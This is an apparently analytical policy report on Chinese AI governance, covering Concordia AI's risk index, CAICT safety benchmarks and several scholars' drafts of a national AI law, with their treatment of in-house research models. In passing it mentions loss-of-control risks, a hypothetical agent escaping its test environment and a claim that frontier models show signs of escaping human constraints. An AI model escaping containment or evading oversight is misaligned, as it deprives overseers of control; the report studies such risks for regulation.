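Independent testing is one way to check companies' claims. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform runs the same tests on models from Chinese and foreign developers, covering cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its Risk Index combines what a model can do with how well its safeguards work, so a very capable model can still get a low score.

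In the platform's earlier results, the index had reached record highs in all four areas. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that the highest score so far rose over a year by 31 percent for cyber offence, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. This maximum depends on the single riskiest model and can never fall, so it is a poor measure of the typical model's risk.

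The results for individual developers are more useful here. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low scores in every area. Scores for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen spiked early and then declined. Those declines are mild evidence of voluntary caution, because they suggest that Chinese developers were improving their safeguards as their models became more capable. The declines came before the GLM-5.3 episode and TC260's latest framework.

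The 2026 results are less reassuring. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were still improving, but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a second version of the platform in July, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes in the tests between the two versions could explain some of that rise. Even so, the May finding fits the way companies are supervised, because misuse of a public model brings complaints and bad publicity, while hardly anyone outside a company notices when a model is slightly harder to control.

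State-backed institutes are also building tests. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, released the second version of its AI Safety Benchmark. AI Safety in China calls it the most comprehensive overhaul so far. The new parts cover self-awareness, deception, loss of control, misuse in dangerous fields, agents, and industries such as energy and finance.

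CAICT's published results have been narrower than its plans. In 2025 they covered only hallucinations and the security of code-writing models. The first results for 2026 covered agents that run on users' devices, many of which struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the risks in the new benchmark. CAICT has also usually left out the models' names, so customers and journalists can't use its results to pressure a careless developer.

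Another institute under MIIT began work on a separate benchmark in July. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that it will assess content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and cover 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654-2025 also has 31 risks in five categories, so the new benchmark may largely test for the existing standard's risks better. That would help developers with filing, but it would add little on hacking or biological weapons.

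Outsiders can generally run all of these tests only on models that a company has released or chosen to show them, which leaves out the in-house models that the research exemption covers. They also see a model after its developer has added safeguards, and they don't learn how earlier versions behaved or whether an agent once got out of its test environment.

Chinese developers' practice of publishing weights partly makes up for this. A researcher who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and measure what it could do without them, which is much harder with a closed American model. Testing the released version of GLM-5.3 this way could give a fair idea of what Z.ai's engineers had been using in-house, but only after they had already used it for some time.

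Testing a released model can still influence the developer's next model. A developer whose model scores poorly on loss of control may change its training, particularly if customers can see the score. But the company decides whether to do so, and it could instead keep its next model in-house, where neither Concordia AI nor CAICT could test it without permission.

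## What a national AI law would change for research

A national AI law could require some of the precautions that companies now take voluntarily and can drop at any time, but China does not have such a law yet. Legal scholars have published several drafts, which differ on whether the law should apply to research and, if so, at what point.

### How a statute would affect the exemption

The research exemption waives only the duties in the Interim Measures. If a national AI law placed duties on developers, those duties would also apply to laboratories that offer no service to the public, even if the law left the exemption in place. If the law covered only public services, the exemption would continue as before.

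Requiring permits for large training runs would take a law or a State Council regulation. The Administrative Licensing Law bars ministries from creating licences through their own rules, so the CAC could not add this requirement by amending the Interim Measures. It could probably require developers to report such runs, but the fines that ministries can set on their own are tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

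### The CASS model law: a permit before development

The strictest draft comes from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution. A team led by the legal scholar Zhou Hui published the first version in August 2023. Concordia AI organised the translation, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

The CASS draft covers the research and development, provision and use of AI. It proposes a "negative list" of AI products and services that could do serious harm. Under Article 24, an organisation would need a government permit before developing or offering anything on the list. The draft has no exemption for universities or for models that stay in-house.

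An applicant for a permit would have to be a legal person established in mainland China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It would need specialist staff, an ethics review system, an emergency plan and technical measures to keep the AI safe and controllable. It would also have to submit a security assessment report, which would be hard to write before the model existed. The regulator would have up to 10 working days for a first check, then normally 45 days to decide. If technical improvements later changed the risks, the developer would have to apply again.

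Whether frontier training would need a permit depends on the list, which the drafters left for regulators to write. Regulators would have to consider how important an AI system is and how much harm it could do if somebody attacked or misused it. They could list the most capable general-purpose models but wouldn't have to. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI wrote in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) that the draft was vague about which abilities count as high-risk and did not explain how the list would relate to ethics reviews.

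Developers of foundation models would have extra duties even if their models were not on the list. Article 43 would require them to manage security risks, publish an annual social responsibility report and set up an independent body of mainly outsiders to supervise development. That would be a real change for a company whose ethics committee is mostly its own staff. But the draft doesn't define a foundation model or set a minimum size, so a university group training a small one might need such a body too.

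The drafting leaves several gaps that matter for closed laboratories:

- After a security incident, developers must notify the companies that provide the AI to others, and only those providers must report to the government. If a model had no provider, nobody would have to report an escape from its test environment.
- In the Chinese text, a "developer" is someone who does only (仅) research and development. Read literally, this covers a pure laboratory but leaves out a company that also runs a chatbot, which the drafters can hardly have intended.
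- Article 33 requires security testing before a system goes into use, which could include in-house use. The general penalty clause starts at Article 34, so it sets no fine for skipping the tests.
- The fine for developing a listed system without a permit is up to 4 percent of the previous year's revenue. A start-up with no revenue would have nothing to pay, although the regulator could order it to stop.

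*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) and *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, June 2025) both kept the negative list. The 2025 version also protects whistleblowers, which could help with internal deployment. In spring 2026 the CASS team outlined ten changes for a version 4.0. AI Safety in China reports that one would require developers of foundation models to monitor, assess and take measures against "extreme safety risks", including technical loss of control, and that another would extend these duties to agents.

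### The 2024 scholars' draft: reporting, with research left out

The *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* proposed by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) would not require a general permit for development. Under Article 49, a developer would need a licence only where another law or administrative regulation required one. Two of the seven drafters, Zhang Linghan and Cheng Ying, had argued in the 2023 debate over generative AI for more room for development.

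Their draft instead puts special duties on "critical AI". This includes AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models that reach "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use". The draft gives no figures for these thresholds. If a model has to meet all three, a very large one with only a few hundred in-house users might not count as critical.

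Developers and providers of critical AI would have to name a person responsible for its safety, assess the risks at least once a year and report to the authorities. They would also need to have an emergency plan and report incidents. The authorities could carry out random inspections. Only providers would have to register, and only after the authorities had told them that their system was critical.

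Article 77 comes closer to what critics of the research exemption want. It would require developers of general-purpose AI to use "value alignment and other technical means" to make it safe, assess it regularly in light of its capabilities and report the results to the government. These duties would apply regardless of how much computing power is used and whether the AI is launched publicly.

The exclusions in Article 95 could undo much of this. The law would not apply to free and open-source AI or to "AI scientific research activities", which the draft doesn't define. A university studying how models learn would clearly qualify as doing research, but a company preparing a chatbot for sale probably would not, because the draft defines developers as those who develop AI products and services. A company training a frontier model to do its own AI research could argue that it was doing science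 and had no product.

The open-source exclusion is even harder to justify for frontier models. If free publication of weights counts as open source, the law could exempt many leading Chinese models while still covering closed models with the same abilities. According to AI Safety in China, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two scholars at Tongji University, see no urgent need to regulate open-source models but warn that a jump in capability could change this quickly. They propose a permanent centre to assess such models by what they can do and how widely they could spread.

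Article 24 of the draft would also let developers train on copyrighted works without permission or payment if they clearly identified the source, and if the use differed from the work's original purpose and did not unreasonably harm the owner. This would settle a question that the Supreme People's Court left open in 2026.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) contrast the "centralized, precautionary" CASS model with the flexible, tiered scholars' draft. Several of them appear to have helped write the CASS draft, so they are not neutral observers. Their contrast is fair for permits, but it partly reverses for reporting. Under the CASS draft, the developer of a foundation model that is not on the negative list would publish a yearly report but would not have to send the government regular safety results, which Article 77 of the scholars' draft would require.

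### The drafts of 2026

Scholars at Nanjing University published a third proposal, an "AI Basic Law", on 9 April 2026. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes it as a 13-page statement of principles that leaves the details to later regulations. The lead author, Chen Kun, had earlier proposed four parallel laws: this basic law and separate ones on risk, innovation and the public sector.

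The Nanjing draft gives developers, providers, deployers and users their own duties, so it covers development. Its high-risk category includes activities that affect life, safety, major property or basic rights, AI in fields such as healthcare and employment, and systems whose abilities could cause systemic risk. The draft lists those abilities as large-scale dissemination, automated decision-making, deep synthesis, social mobilisation and cross-border diffusion. Most of these describe what happens once many people see or use a system. The list omits hacking and help with biological weapons, although a regulator could try to cover them under life and safety.

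In October 2026 four institutes, three of them at Zhejiang University, released another expert draft. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) presents it as addressing questions such as whether a company may train on an illustrator's work without permission and who is liable when a language model gets something wrong. Scholars told Caixin that the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before they can act, and the burden on smaller firms. It therefore seems unlikely to add a permit requirement for training, but Caixin's report does not discuss a threshold, a research exemption or penalties.

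| | CASS model law (2023 version) | Scholars' draft (2024) | Nanjing basic law (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A place on the negative list; separate duties for foundation models | "Critical AI", including foundation models above an unspecified level; general-purpose AI | Effects on safety, rights or major interests, or abilities that could cause systemic risk |
| Main duty before release | A permit for listed work; outside supervision of foundation models | Regular safety assessments, with reports to the authorities | Duties for each role, with details left to later rules |
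| Exemption for research | None | Scientific research; free and open-source AI | None mentioned by AI Safety in China |
| Highest fine | 4% of revenue for work without a permit; RMB 50 million or 4% of revenue for other serious breaches | RMB 50 million or 5% of turnover | None mentioned by AI Safety in China |

### What would happen to the in-house coding model

The drafts would treat the Hangzhou company's coding model, which only its own engineers use, quite differently.

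Under the CASS draft, the company would need a permit before training if the model was on the negative list. The second paragraph of Article 24 bans unlicensed research and development within the scope of the list. This weakens the argument that an in-house tool is exempt because the list covers "products and services" and the tool is neither. If the model was not on the list, the company would not have to file anything, because only providers file. It would still need an outside supervisory body if the authorities treated it as a foundation model developer.

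Under the scholars' draft, the company could train the model without seeking approval. If the model could do many kinds of work, the company would have to test it regularly and report the results, unless it convinced the authorities that the project was scientific research. The company could also try to escape the law by publishing the weights for free, which would be a strange reason to exempt it, since anyone could then use a model with strong hacking abilities.

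Under the Nanjing draft, whether an in-house model is high-risk would depend on a later regulation. Such a model has few users and therefore little power to mobilise society, but it might qualify as high-risk if it made automated decisions in an important system.

The CASS draft would therefore end the research exemption for training frontier models if regulators put those models on the list, and would partly end it even if they didn't. The scholars' draft would write a research exemption into statute. That exemption is narrower than the present one because a company's permanent use of its own commercial system isn't obviously scientific research, but wider because it covers open-source models that the public can use. The Nanjing draft would make it possible to end the exemption later. If the legislature passed no general law, or one limited to public services, the exemption would stay as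 it is.

### Choosing a threshold

None of the three drafts in the table sets a number. There is good reason to avoid one, since a figure fixed in a statute could be out of date within a year or two. A law could instead require a ministry to set and review the figure, just as the CASS draft leaves the negative list to regulators.

The kind of threshold matters more than the exact figure. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but learns what the model can do only during or after training. Duties that apply before training therefore have to rely mainly on computing power or the developer's plans, while duties to restrict access to a model or protect its weights can depend on test results.

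Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, wants the law to identify risk by both where people use AI and what it can do. In a September 2026 speech reported by China Science Daily's *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (2026), Li also called for rules on agents' identity, permissions, records and control, and for a basic AI law soon. A law that considered capability as well as use would also consider in-house models.

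An essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), warns against letting anxiety about risk shape the law. It objects to treating all AI alike, regardless of stage, ability and setting. This is a good argument against requiring a permit for all development, but a much weaker one against a rule for a handful of very large training runs, since such a rule is based on those differences.

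### Arguments over permits, notice and leniency

Zhou Hui has made the fullest case for a law that covers AI development. In a late 2025 essay summarised by AI Safety in China, Zhou rejects the idea of developing AI first and regulating it later, because AI's risks affect whole systems and need early intervention. Zhou wants the law to cover AI from design and training to retirement, and proposes a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or use of a particular high-risk technology, under strict conditions to prevent abuse of this power.

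The safety valve would not burden ordinary research until the State Council used it, but it would work best alongside a duty to report the largest training runs or worrying test results.

Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same CASS law institute as Zhou, prefers to regulate particular fields first and write a unified law when the time is right. In a July interview in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi argued that uses of AI vary so much that a law covering all of them could end up as empty principles, and that court cases and local rules could provide experience first. Zhi also wants lawmakers to support basic research, use regulatory sandboxes and tolerate mistakes. AI Safety in China reports that two state media articles in April went further. One said conditions were not ripe for a unified law, and the other said a systematic law was "not advisable" because it would be too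 rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

The rigidity of permits is a serious problem. Under the CASS draft, a developer whose new training method changed the risks would need a fresh permit, and could lose two months each time. Developers might respond by describing every improvement as minor, and the regulator would then learn little from the paperwork. A notice requirement would cause less delay, because work can begin without waiting for a reply. It would also give officials less power, since they would have to find grounds to intervene after reading the notice.

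In Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), several experts say that lawmakers face the "Collingridge dilemma", in which a technology is easy to regulate early on, when its dangers are hard to foresee, but expensive to regulate by the time they are clear. For frontier training, this favours requiring developers to notify regulators over requiring them to get permits. Regulators could then learn what developers were doing without deciding in advance which projects to forbid.

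The same report gives an example of existing law being enforced at the training stage. In September 2025, police found that a company supplying training data for generative models had handled faces and other sensitive biometric data without the required impact assessment. They imposed an administrative penalty and ordered the company to correct the problem. This case is better evidence than fines on consumer apps that data law can be enforced before a model has users, but it involved a data supplier, and the violation was unrelated to what a model could do.

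Experts also disagree about how much liability developers should bear. Li Shiliang, a member of the National People's Congress who heads the Sichuan lawyers' association, told Procuratorate Daily that tougher liability for developers and those who control AI was needed to stop abuses. 新京报's *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？* (2026) reports that Yu Fei, a vice-president of China University of Political Science and Law, wants liability to match what a developer does and how much it can control. At the same November seminar, Pan Weijiang, the dean of Beihang University's law school, favoured product liability combined with risk tiers. Product liability would do little about a model that never leaves the laboratory, because there is no product and usually no customer who could sue.

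Both of the longer drafts provide for leniency. Under Article 93 of the scholars' draft, the authorities could reduce or waive penalties for an organisation that ran an effective compliance system, cooperated with investigators and corrected the problem. The CASS draft would treat a violation as minor if the organisation's compliance system met the required standard. This could encourage a laboratory to report an accident instead of hiding it. But the CASS draft does not make leniency depend on reporting, so a company could hide an accident and rely on its compliance system for leniency if officials found out.

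徐 and 张 (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, suggest a clear safety floor as a compromise, so that officials don't stretch the idea of security until it harms innovation. For research, the floor might require containing dangerous models, protecting their weights and reporting serious accidents.

### Where the official law stands

The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023. The legislature's later plans were vaguer, and at the end of 2025, AI Safety in China concluded that a comprehensive law was still under consideration but not urgent.

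Official statements about an AI law became more definite in 2026. During the annual session of the National People's Congress, the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up research on AI legislation that year. In its legislative plan, published on 11 May, the State Council called for faster progress on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress published its own plan the same day. In it, the committee asked the responsible bodies to research and draft AI legislation promptly and said it would schedule a review as circumstances allowed, according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). Zhi described this as a place on the preparatory list, which doesn't commit the legislature to a date. The Standing Committee normally considers a bill three times before it votes.

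On 3 November, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised to speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law and separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, made the announcement and also promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the announcement the next day, noted that China still had no national AI law.

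The phrase "the whole life cycle" is, by itself, weak evidence that the research exemption will end. It would naturally include training, but Wang applied it to standards and norms and did not say that the law itself would impose duties on closed laboratories. Official guidance has covered development for some time without changing the exemption.

Local governments are also experimenting with AI legislation. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes local legislation as a way to explore more forward-looking safety rules. National lawmakers could copy the rules that work, or decide that local rules have made a national law less urgent.

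Political leaders have paid more attention to the dangers that worry critics of the exemption. Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control over AI in a July 2026 speech. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The speech and the essay create no legal duty, but they make it easier for an official drafter to propose one.

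The only AI provision the legislature has adopted in a general statute is the article added to the Cybersecurity Law, which assigns tasks to the state but not to developers. The scholars' drafts are not bills, and such drafts can have little influence on the final law, as happened with the PIPL. In DigiChina's forum, Graham Webster recalls that CASS scholars wrote a version of that law in 2005 at a government office's request. The work then stalled for years, and little of their text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

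The drafting groups at CASS and the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) have been working more closely together, which may give them more influence this time. Drafters from both groups discussed the case for a law in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (杨, 张 and colleagues, 2024), and AI Safety in China reports that many of the guest experts the CUPL group invited in 2026 had also worked on the CASS draft. Both groups now call for the law to address extreme risks throughout the AI life cycle. They have not publicly agreed on whether a laboratory should need permission to train a frontier model or only have to report it.
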